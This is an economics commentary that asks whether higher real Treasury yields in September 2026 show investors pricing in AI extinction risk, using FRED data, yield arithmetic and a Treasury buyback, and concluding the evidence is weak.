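The odds that AI will cause human extinction became a subject of public alarm in September 2026, and real yields rose that month. FRED's average ten-year real yield rose from 2.40% in August to 2.64% in September and 2.78% in October. The twenty-year yield rose from 2.76% in August to 2.92% in September.

If fear of extinction had caused the whole September increase, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by about 2.3 percentage points for the next ten years and 3.1 points for the next twenty. Those figures are consistent with each other. Chinn found that the year's rise was mostly in real rates, which also fits, because extinction risk should raise the yields on TIPS and ordinary bonds equally. But a change in expected monetary policy would also raise ten-year yields more than twenty-year ones and appear mainly in real rates.

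The move was also not unusually large. The monthly average changed by at least 24 basis points in nine of the 36 months from 2022 to 2024. Yields had been rising since the spring, and the ten-year yield was even higher in December.

A recent Treasury buyback is a small piece of evidence that bondholders aren't panicking. Kotok reports that on September 24 the Treasury tried to buy back up to $6 billion of its bonds and found too few sellers. Bondholders who feared they wouldn't live to be repaid should have been glad to sell. But Kotok suspects that many holders had matched their bonds to long-term obligations and didn't want to break the match. A pension fund would behave this way whatever its manager thought about AI.

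Share prices would be even harder to interpret, since an extra 2.3% chance of extinction would justify only about a 2.3% fall in the whole market.
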